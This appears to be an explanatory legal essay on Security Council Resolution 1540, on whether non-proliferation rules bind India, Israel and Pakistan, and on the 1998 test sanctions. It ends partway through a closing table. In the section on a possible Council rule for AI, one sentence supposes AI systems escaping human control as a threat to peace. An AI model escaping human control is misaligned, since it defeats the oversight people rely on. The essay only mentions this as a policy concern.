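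In February 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries through a private smuggling network. The NPT regulates states and deals only indirectly with such traffickers. The United States had already asked the Council for a resolution, and the five permanent members negotiated a draft among themselves before showing it to the others. Datan, in *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), describes how the draft narrowed from a broad initiative against proliferation into a code of conduct that all five could accept. Varadarajan, in *India, Pak join forces against US move on N-proliferation* (2004), reports that after China threatened a veto, the United States removed a passage authorising states to intercept suspect ships on the high seas. The Council adopted the text by fifteen votes to none on 28 April 2004.

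The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* affirms that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. This finding of a general danger let the Council impose binding rules under Chapter VII, as a Chatham House briefing from the time explains.

The UN Security Council imposed three main duties on "all States". They must not support non-state actors who try to obtain or use these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors from making, acquiring, moving or using them, or from helping or financing anyone who does. They must also control the weapons and related materials within their borders by accounting for them, guarding them, policing the border and licensing exports. A non-state actor is any person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned.

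These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan as fully as to any party to the NPT. The American representative said at the vote that all states needed adequate controls over nuclear material and expertise, not just those in a particular treaty. But the resolution does not require any state to give up its own weapons. A government's weapons scientists act under its lawful authority, so the ban on non-state actors does not cover them. Paragraph 5 also leaves the rights and duties of NPT parties unchanged. The resolution therefore bound states outside the NPT to rules on guarding and exporting nuclear material, but not to the treaty's central promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

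### What Pakistan and India said

Pakistan held an elected seat in 2004 and voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004) that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He said that a body of fifteen states was not representative and could not enforce the disarmament duties of five members that had both nuclear weapons and vetoes. He also listed the changes Pakistan had obtained over three revisions: the sponsors had grouped the binding paragraphs together, made clear that no state had to join a treaty, and added the word "henceforth". Pakistan read that word as ruling out retroactive effect, which was useful to it because it was Khan's home country. Akram added that Pakistan would accept no inspection of its nuclear facilities.

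India had no seat on the Council and so could not vote, though it spoke in an open debate six days earlier. The day before the vote, its ambassador, Nambiar (2004), set out its position in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*. He supported the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists but objected to the Council's growing habit of assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers", which he said the Charter had not envisaged. He wrote that India could not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined, or outside standards on matters for its parliament if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests or sovereignty.

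The letter could not exempt India, because states cannot attach reservations to a Council decision and there is no equivalent of the persistent objector. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

India then did what the resolution required. In November 2004 the Permanent Mission of India (2004) sent the Council's new monitoring committee *India's national report on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540*. Preparing such reports showed officials the gaps in India's controls, according to IDSA's *UNSCR 1540*, from an Indian defence research institute, and in May 2005 parliament passed an act to fill them. Indian officials have said that the act fulfils the country's obligations under the resolution. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), from the UN's disarmament office, reports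 that by February 2026 India was running a course on 1540 and export controls for officials from nine countries, although it had denied the Council's authority to make the rule. India's own interest in keeping nuclear material from terrorists, and in looking like a responsible nuclear power, probably explains more of its compliance than Article 25 does.

### Twenty-two years of compliance

The resolution asked states to report within six months on what they had done. By March 2026, 185 UN members had filed a first report, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by the research group Security Council Report. That number has not changed since at least 2023, when the 1540 Committee counted eight states that had never reported.

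Reporting is a poor measure of compliance, since a state can describe weak laws or fail to enforce good ones. The 1540 Committee records each state's measures in a table, but its *1540 Matrices* page says that these tables are not a tool for measuring compliance. Export controls are a better test, because paragraph 3 makes them compulsory. UNODA reports as progress that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed national export control laws. Many governments lack money and trained staff, and Council members said in March 2026 that access to technical help was limited.

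The Council has done little to close the gap. Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states that fail to comply. In March 2026, six of the nine posts in the committee's group of experts were filled, and the committee had no chair because Council members were still bargaining over committee chairs. Any member can block the experts' proposals. Russia wants the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States complains that one member's opposition has kept them away from regional meetings. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* calls these objections "unwarranted". The Council's next full review is due by December 2027.

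### May the Council make general law?

The legal scholar Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers in resolution 1373, because the Charter lets it respond to specific situations, not impose general duties without a time limit. The Charter's text gives this view some support. The measures listed in Article 41 look like sanctions against a wrongdoer. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for plans to regulate armaments "to be submitted to the Members", which would be a strange requirement if the Council could simply impose them.

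Defenders reply that Article 39 does not limit threats to a particular place or government, and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, since the list begins with "may include". Article 26 can be read as covering permanent arms control in peacetime, which leaves the Council's emergency powers intact. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote in 2002 that the Council had started to legislate, and welcomed this if it did so prudently, because treaties take too long. Stefan Talmon (2005) also accepted general rules, but only on single issues, in proportion to a threat and with the support of states generally. Eric Rosand, who had worked on counter-terrorism for the American government, defended the practice that year too and stressed wide consultation. All three could appeal to Article 25, on the argument that states consented to the Council's later decisions when they joined the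 UN, much as shareholders who adopt a company's rules accept later votes they lose.

Joining the UN is a real form of consent, but under Article 25 members accept decisions made "in accordance with the present Charter", and critics dispute whether the Charter allows general law-making. The consent is also old, and some of it came from governments that their people had not chosen. India signed the Charter in 1945 under British rule, though it has stayed in the UN since independence.

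States' conduct since 2004 is better evidence. Nearly all of them have reported under resolution 1540, the Council has repeatedly renewed the committee that oversees it, and no government appears to have refused to comply on the ground that the resolution was invalid. Courts are unlikely to decide the question, since the ICJ said in its Namibia opinion that it has no power of judicial review over the Council. The Council can probably make general rules against a defined danger if most states support them. A permanent code for a whole industry would be much harder to justify.

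### A Council rule on AI

To impose a limit on AI, the Council would first have to determine that there is a threat to the peace. It has interpreted that phrase broadly. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though the outbreak involved no attack. It could say the same of AI systems that escape human control.

Resolution 1540 offers a model for an AI rule because it covers non-state actors, and private companies do most AI development. The Council could order every state to forbid non-state actors to train certain systems without safeguards, and to control exports of the chips needed to train them. It would have to change 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. A company with a government licence could claim that exclusion, so a state that opposed the rule could exempt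 its developers by licensing them.

The resolution may already require part of this. Its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that could be used to design biological weapons. If a state listed an AI model for that reason, it would arguably have to control the model's export under paragraph 3. At a forum on the resolution in Manila in March 2026, officials and companies discussed AI and semiconductors as a central challenge for export controls.

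A Security Council resolution is a much stronger tool than custom against a small holdout state. The holdout's protests would make no legal difference, and nobody would have to prove *opinio juris*. Trade treaties may forbid an embargo on chips, but if the Council ordered one, Article 103 of the UN Charter would give that order priority. The Council could also authorise force, which states may not use merely because another state has breached a duty owed to all states.

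The Security Council cannot impose a rule on the United States or China against their will, because each can veto any resolution. A permanent member must abstain on some decisions about disputes to which it is a party, but not on decisions under Chapter VII, so it can veto sanctions against itself. It can also protect a friendly state, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they could use the Council to extend it to nearly every state within weeks, provided that no other permanent member objected and enough elected members joined them. The limit would formally bind the two countries as well, but no one could use the Council to enforce it against them. Akram made the same complaint about nuclear disarmament in 2004.

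### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject several times, but it appears to have made no binding decision. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security issue, without imposing emission limits. Russia vetoed it, and India also voted against it.

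On 23 September 2026, company heads briefed the Council at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei wanted international agreements to outlaw AI-assisted work on biological weapons. He also asked for shared testing standards, better evaluation and verification, and a way for countries to report serious safety incidents internationally. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI created by the General Assembly, told members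 that they faced a threat none of them could contain alone.

Amodei was asking for agreements that states would negotiate and could decline, not for an order under Chapter VII. Governments were divided even on that. Barrot called for an international framework, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation limited to sharing good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Because the United States has a veto, the Council cannot impose a general limit on AI development while the United States holds that position.

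A rule against helping terrorists build biological weapons with AI has better prospects, because all five permanent members voted in 2004 to keep such weapons from terrorists. It would restrict what companies let users do, but not how powerful a system any state may build.

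## Do nuclear non-proliferation rules bind India, Israel and Pakistan?

No rule of international law clearly prohibits India, Israel or Pakistan from having nuclear weapons. The NPT does not bind them because they never joined it, and the evidence for a customary ban on acquiring the weapons is weak. A customary duty to negotiate disarmament is more plausible, but in 2016 the ICJ dismissed the cases that would have tested it.

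### The bargain and the cut-off date

The NPT sets different obligations for nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. The Centre for International Law's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) reproduces its eleven articles in full. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to acquire them. Article III requires those other parties to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of their nuclear material goes into weapons. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

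Article IX(3) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so, with China the last, in October 1964. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, and Israel has never openly tested one. The treaty is open to all states, but these three could join only as states without nuclear weapons, so they would have to dismantle their arsenals and admit inspectors. South Africa scrapped its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

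Moving the date would be very difficult. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Many of those governments gave up the option of nuclear weapons and would see little reason to reward states that did not.

The treaty still affects outsiders through its parties. Articles I and III restrict what parties may do for "any non-nuclear-weapon State", whether or not that state has joined, and India is one by the treaty's definition. A party may not sell India uranium or enrichment equipment for peaceful use unless safeguards cover the material. That duty binds the seller, much as the Antarctic Treaty obliges only its own parties to discourage others from activities that contravene it.

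### Why they stayed out

India's main public objection is that the NPT discriminates. In its written defence to the ICJ, India (2015) said that in the 1960s it had wanted the nuclear powers to agree to give up their arsenals and all other states to agree not to build any. It said the 1968 text lacked this balance, at a time when India's security worries were growing. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. In April 1968 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that India would be guided "entirely by our self-enlightenment and the considerations of national security". India repeated its rejection in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and again in 2000.

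The charge of discrimination accurately describes the treaty, which gives five states a status that no other state can earn. Its defenders answer that the cutoff date recognized existing arsenals that nobody could undo in 1968, and that Article VI was meant to make the inequality temporary. That answer has weakened, because the five still have their arsenals more than half a century later. But discrimination alone does not explain India's choice to build the bomb, since a state could reject an unequal treaty and still not build one. India's fear of China, and later of Pakistan, must account for much of it.

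Pakistan's reasons for staying out of the NPT centred on India. For years it offered to join if India did, and it proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in South Asia. After the 1998 tests it moved towards demanding recognition as a nuclear power. In its written reply to the ICJ, Pakistan said it was not "directly concerned" with the obligations in the NPT, The Express Tribune reported.

Israel has argued that the treaty does not reliably stop its own members from developing nuclear weapons, and that limits on arms in the Middle East must come after a stable peace. Evidence supports the first claim. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party since 1970, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

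### Is there a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons?

Supporters of a ban can point out that the treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), and that all but five have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most have kept that promise, including several that could have built a bomb quickly.

To decide whether a treaty provision had become custom, the ICJ asked in the North Sea cases whether it could work as a general rule of law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons is hard to state as one because it exempts the five states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. If the exemption became part of the custom, it would permanently favour those five. Without it, they would be in breach, which none of them accepts.

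Richard Baxter's paradox is also unusually strong here, because so few states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists five: India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Sudan. All but South Sudan have nuclear weapons. South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has no means of making them, so its abstention is not evidence of what it thinks the law requires. The International Law Commission considers the practice of non-parties especially valuable evidence, and that practice therefore counts against a ban.

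The ICJ also said in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. A ban could still develop later, but governments have given little sign of one since. The Security Council condemned India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests and urged them to join the NPT, but it did not say that possessing the weapons was already illegal. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to let India buy civilian supplies, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought its nuclear arsenal was illegal.

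If a customary ban on acquiring nuclear weapons did form, the three states would not be equally well placed to escape it. India called itself "a persistent objector to that treaty" in its 2015 pleading. Persistent objection can exempt a state only from customary rules, but India's record of objecting to such a ban is very good, because it objected publicly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was finished and has continued to do so. Pakistan's record is weaker, because its offer to accept the rule if India does too sounds more like bargaining over terms than refusal.

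Israel would have the weakest claim to be a persistent objector, because a persistent objector has to tell other states what it refuses to accept, and Israel has never openly claimed a right to the bomb. It has never admitted having nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan 'breaches obligations' on nuclear arms, UN court told*), and its formula since the 1960s has been that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. Its silence is probably strategic, since it deters enemies without pushing Arab governments to respond in kind and spares the United States an argument about non-proliferation. But other governments could cite that silence as a sign that Israel knows the weapons are unlawful.

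### Resolution 487

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad that France had built for Iraq. Israel said that Iraq meant to use it to make bombs and that the attack was self-defence. On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns" the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter and says Iraq is entitled to redress. It notes that Iraq was a party to the NPT, that the IAEA had found Iraq's safeguards satisfactory, and that Israel had not joined the treaty.

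Paragraph 5 then "calls upon" Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards urgently. That is the language of a request, and the resolution does not mention Chapter VII or ask Israel to join the NPT or disarm. The condemnation and the safeguards request have very different legal weight. The condemnation rests on the ban on force, which binds Israel as a UN member, but Israel had no existing duty to place these facilities under safeguards. Israel has not complied, and its reactor at Dimona remains closed to IAEA inspectors.

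Staying out of the NPT leaves Israel free of the treaty's limits on its own programme, but the resolution also shows that Israel has no right to enforce those limits on a member by bombing it.

### Does everyone owe a duty to negotiate disarmament?

The better candidate for a binding rule is the duty to negotiate disarmament in Article VI of the NPT. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said unanimously that states have an obligation to pursue these negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. It discussed the obligation mainly as part of the NPT and did not say whether non-parties owed it, though it added that any realistic search for disarmament needs the cooperation of all states. Mohammed Bedjaoui, then the Court's President, wrote separately that the duty had probably become customary international law.

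A duty to negotiate can apply to every state in the same way, unlike a ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, so it passes the North Sea test more easily. India's voting record also supports the argument for such a duty. India told the ICJ that it was the only nuclear-armed state to sponsor and vote for the General Assembly's yearly resolution following up the 1996 opinion. That resolution calls on all states to start negotiating a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons.

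India denied that this made the duty to negotiate legally binding. It argued that no such "accepted principle of international law" existed, and that Article VI could not be separated from the rest of a treaty it had refused to join. The second argument is weak, because the ICJ has accepted since 1969 that a single treaty provision can become customary law. The first is stronger. A government can vote for negotiations because it wants them, without believing that the law requires them, and a vote for a long resolution is weak evidence of a state's view on any one sentence in it. A court would have to look at how India and other states explained their votes.

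Even if India owes the duty, a breach would be hard to prove. Article VI does not require any state to disarm alone, and India can say that it has asked for talks for decades and that others have refused. The best evidence against India is the growth of its arsenal, which the Marshall Islands relied on in its court case.

### The Marshall Islands cases

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands, which had joined the NPT in 1995, filed cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) against all nine nuclear-armed states. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the court's general jurisdiction. The claim against Britain relied on Article VI both as a treaty duty and as custom. India and Pakistan were outside the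 treaty, so the claims against them relied on custom alone. According to the ICJ's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the application accused India of failing to negotiate while acting to "improve and expand its nuclear forces".

India argued that the Marshall Islands was in effect asking the Court to impose the NPT on it. It also raised several objections to jurisdiction. One was that the Court could not judge India's part in a negotiation among many states when most of them were absent from the case. Another was that the Marshall Islands had filed a day too early, because India did not accept cases from states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before. Pakistan sent a written defence but did not attend the hearing.

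Some specialists thought the Marshall Islands' lawyers argued the claim about custom poorly. Arms Control Law's *Marshall Islands ICJ Cases Get Underway and Bear Out My Concerns* (2016), a blog post from the week of the hearings, said the lawyers would not deserve the credit if the judges did accept Article VI as customary law.

The judges never reached that question. On 5 October 2016 they dismissed all three cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), on the Indian case, explains that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the other state positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two speeches. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged the nuclear powers to intensify their efforts, which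 the Court read as encouragement rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its delegate said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". India attended the conference, but the Court thought the statement too general to call for a response because it did not say what India had done wrong.

The votes were close. In the Indian case, the judges upheld the objection by nine to seven, then held by ten to six that they could not proceed to the merits. In the Pakistani case, they found by nine to seven that there was no dispute (International Court of Justice, *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by Pakistan*, 2016). In the British case, they split eight to eight, and President Abraham's casting vote broke the tie. A vote of nine to seven then ended that case.

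Vice-President Yusuf was the judge who voted differently in the Indian and British cases. He saw no real opposition between the Marshall Islands and India, because India had voted for disarmament talks, but he saw the beginnings of a dispute with Britain. He rejected the awareness test in both cases and warned that it would invite applicants to file the same claim again. The test is hard to defend on practical grounds, since by 2016 the parties had been arguing about the duty for two years. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted to uphold the objection each time. Judges from Japan and Italy did the same, so the votes don't prove bias, but they did not help the Court's standing among states that favour disarmament.

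Britain is a party to the NPT and won on the same ground as the other two, so the outcome does not show that staying outside the treaty protected India or Pakistan. The judgments left open whether a customary duty exists. A second attempt would be harder because in 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons, and Pakistan narrowed its own to exclude matters of national security.

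### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, making promises that India, Israel and Pakistan never made. In 1992 it admitted IAEA inspectors, who found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it said it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day.

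Article X, the withdrawal clause, requires three months' notice but does not provide for suspending the notice and resuming it ten years later. The parties have never formally settled whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect. The official count of parties reaches 191 only if it includes North Korea, but many lists, including Padova's, class it as a non-party.

The answer matters less than it seems for North Korea. A state that leaves a treaty is still responsible for breaches it committed as a member, and North Korea had begun its weapons programme before 2003. Since 2006, Security Council orders have also required it to give up the weapons, whatever the answer. The Council has never given India, Israel or Pakistan such an order. One reason is that they broke no promise to the treaty's parties. Another is that the United States would very probably veto an order for Israel to disarm.

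### The position in 2026

None of the three has moved towards joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India's government said in 2009 that there was "no question" of its joining as a state without nuclear weapons. During the Marshall Islands litigation, an Indian diplomatic source told The Hindu that the treaty's provisions "cannot be extended to India as a legal obligation" (*No legal obligation to NPT, says India*). Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026) reports the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's count of 12,241 warheads in the nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025. The institute estimates that about 440 of these belonged to India, Israel and Pakistan together, and about 90 per cent to the United States and Russia.

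The parties review the treaty every five years. At the 2000 conference they agreed to urge India, Israel, Pakistan and Cuba to join promptly and without conditions, and Cuba joined in 2002. The eleventh conference went through four drafts but ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes the conference president, Do Hung Viet, calling the result "disastrous for this regime".

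The disagreement was chiefly about Iran, which is a party to the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme in a modest text that otherwise reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews. L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that the drafters had also removed every mention of North Korea in an effort to reach consensus.

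An agreed text would not have bound states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it could have been modest evidence of what states think the law requires. Without it, a customary rule is a little harder to prove. The draft also no longer called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until it expired in February 2026. India has complained since 1968 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of disarmament was not serious, and the two largest nuclear powers now have no treaty limiting their arsenals.

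## What did pressure on India and Pakistan achieve after their 1998 nuclear tests?

India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons and stayed out of the NPT after their 1998 tests, despite a unanimous Security Council resolution, American sanctions and delays to international loans. But neither has announced another test, and India later accepted tighter export controls and some international inspection in return for nuclear trade. The pressure's role in this is disputed, partly because India declared a halt to testing before most of the pressure began.

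### The tests and the test-ban treaty

India exploded nuclear devices in the desert at Pokhran on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested its own in the Chagai Hills of Baluchistan on 28 May and in the Kharan desert, in the same province, on 30 May.

Before its 1998 tests, India had refused to sign the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, and they include India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, China and Russia, among others, insisted on this rule because they did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join and blocked the treaty at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Supporters then took the treaty to the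 UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

The test-ban treaty's entry-into-force rule did not bind India. Legally, it gave India a veto over the treaty, which has still not entered into force. But politically, it meant India could expect growing pressure to sign. The National Interest's *No Surprise* argues that India tested mainly for its own security, when the indefinite extension of the NPT and the new test ban seemed to be ending its chance to join the nuclear club. If so, the effort to bring India under the rules helped cause it to test sooner.

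### Resolution 1172

The UN Security Council adopted *Security Council resolution 1172 (1998) on international peace and security* on 6 June 1998. Its verbs get weaker as the requests get more ambitious. The Council "demands" that India and Pakistan refrain from further tests. It "calls upon" them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the ballistic missiles to carry them, to refrain from deploying the weapons, and to stop producing fissile material (the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs). It also asks them to confirm that they will not export weapons technology. It only "urges" them to join the NPT and the CTBT "without delay and without conditions", and to resume talks with each other, including on Kashmir.

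In Resolution 1172, the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, and the only thing it "decides" is to keep the matter on its agenda. Some of the text might still have been binding, because the ICJ said in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a Council decision can bind members outside Chapter VII, depending on its wording and circumstances. Only the demand to stop testing might qualify, and the Council attached no penalty to it. According to the United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998), Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, noted that the text contained no economic sanctions and called those that some governments had already imposed unjustified.

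Both countries rejected the resolution, and the Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998) reproduces their statements. In a letter two days before the vote, India's ambassador, Kamalesh Sharma, called the request to join treaties "tantamount to coercion" and said it violated the principle that a state must freely consent to a treaty. Pakistan's ambassador told the Council that "treaty provisions cannot be enforced on non-parties".

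Pakistan's statement correctly summarized Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, but the Council had not claimed to enforce the NPT. India's complaint went further than the law does. Under Article 52 of the Convention, a treaty is void if a state agreed to it because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Developing countries at the Vienna conference wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but obtained only a separate declaration condemning it. If India had joined the NPT to escape sanctions, its consent would almost certainly have been valid.

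Most speakers said the tests endangered peace and non-proliferation, not that they breached a treaty. New Zealand came closest to a legal accusation. Its representative said that the duty to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations, which the ICJ had affirmed in 1996, applied to India and Pakistan as much as to other states. Statements like this, in which an NPT party tells non-parties what general law requires of them, can help to prove custom, but this was only one speech.

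### Sanctions and suspended loans

The tests automatically brought American sanctions under the Glenn Amendment, a 1994 law that applied to any country, other than the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, that exploded a nuclear device. The president had to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, oppose international loans to the country, and bar American banks from lending to its government. The law gave him no power to waive the sanctions, and no country had triggered it before.

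Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, count fourteen countries that suspended bilateral aid. Only Japan's cuts involved large sums, including $1.2 billion in development loans to India.

The international lenders mattered more. On 12 June the foreign ministers of the G8, the main industrial democracies and Russia, met in London. Their communiqué, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998), repeated the Council's main requests. The ministers agreed to work to postpone World Bank and other international loans, except those for basic human needs. The United States could not have blocked the loans alone, since it held less than 18 per cent of the votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Even the seven largest Western economies together had only about 45 per cent, so they needed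 support from others, such as the Nordic countries.

Governments could apply most of this pressure without showing that India or Pakistan had broken any rule, because withholding aid or new loans is normally retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

### Why Pakistan was hit harder

India's economy suffered modestly. Net capital inflows in April to June 1998 were about $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, or roughly 1 per cent of national income. Official aid hardly fell, because money from earlier loans kept arriving after the sanctions stopped new ones. India also had $26 billion in foreign currency reserves, enough for about six months of imports, and it raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Its stock market fell 27 per cent between the tests and the end of the year, but Morrow and Carriere blame that mainly on the government's economic policies.

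Pakistan was already in financial trouble, with reserves of only $1.4 billion, and it was relying on an IMF programme that still had $1.2 billion to pay out. The American-led coalition blocked that money, and private lenders and investors lost confidence. By early November the reserves had fallen to $458 million. The rupee lost more than a quarter of its value on the open market between May and mid-July, and the government cut its growth forecast from 6 per cent to 3.1 per cent. A $1.5 billion rescue package from Arab banks stalled because the lenders wanted Pakistan to settle with the IMF first.

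Pakistan's government caused some of the damage itself. On the day of its first tests, it froze foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home. The American sanctions on aid made little difference, because the United States had already cut off aid in 1990 over the nuclear programme.

The sanctions hurt Pakistan more than India, although Pakistan tested second, in response to India's tests, and had long offered to join the NPT if India did. How much they hurt each country depended more on its reliance on foreign lenders than on its decision to test.

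### How the pressure eased

The United States first loosened its sanctions to protect its wheat farmers. Pakistan was the leading foreign buyer of American white wheat, and its winter wheat auctions were due in mid-July 1998. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* reports that the Senate rushed through an exemption by 98 votes to none. In October Congress let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year. President Clinton used this power on 6 November, less than six months after the tests, and allowed American officials to support IMF and World Bank loans to Pakistan again.

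Meanwhile Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, had begun talks with Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that December. They met fourteen times over about two years. The United States wanted India to sign the CTBT, stop producing fissile material, limit its missiles and tighten export controls, and it held similar talks with Pakistan. In September 1998 both countries indicated they were ready to join the CTBT, but neither signed. In October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratifying it, which made it harder for American diplomats to press India. Talbott later wrote that Singh had come closer to achieving his aims than Talbott had to achieving his own.

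After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, and on 22 September he waived the remaining sanctions that the tests had triggered. Neither India nor Pakistan had joined either treaty or stopped its weapons programme.

### The 2008 exemption for India

Governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's first nuclear test in 1974 to coordinate their nuclear exports. Its guidelines are not a treaty, but from 1992 members generally refused to supply a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless IAEA safeguards covered all its nuclear facilities, a condition that excluded India.

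In July 2005 Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010) describes the law of December 2006 that allowed him to waive the American restrictions. On 6 September 2008 the Group exempted India by consensus. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had "voluntarily" undertaken to do:

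- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for the civilian facilities
- refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that do not have it
- run an effective system of export controls and follow the Group's own guidelines
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
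- work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.

The waiver does not say what would happen if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out. But the Group based its decision on these undertakings, and any member can call for consultations if circumstances change. The 2006 American law explicitly ends its waivers if India explodes another device.

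The peace organisation WILPF said that the exemption violated the NPT and that the United States had pressured six reluctant governments into accepting it. The legal claim is only partly convincing. Article III of the NPT requires safeguards on the material a party supplies, and the exemption keeps that condition. But in 1995 the treaty's parties agreed that new supply deals should require safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption dropped both requirements for India, which left its military reactors uninspected. India can also use imported uranium in its power stations and keep more of its own for weapons.

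Pakistan asked for similar treatment but did not get it, largely because of Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. China kept building reactors there anyway.

### What became of each demand

| What the Council asked for in 1998 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No further tests | Neither country has announced a test since 30 May 1998. |
| Join the NPT and the CTBT | Neither has joined either treaty. |
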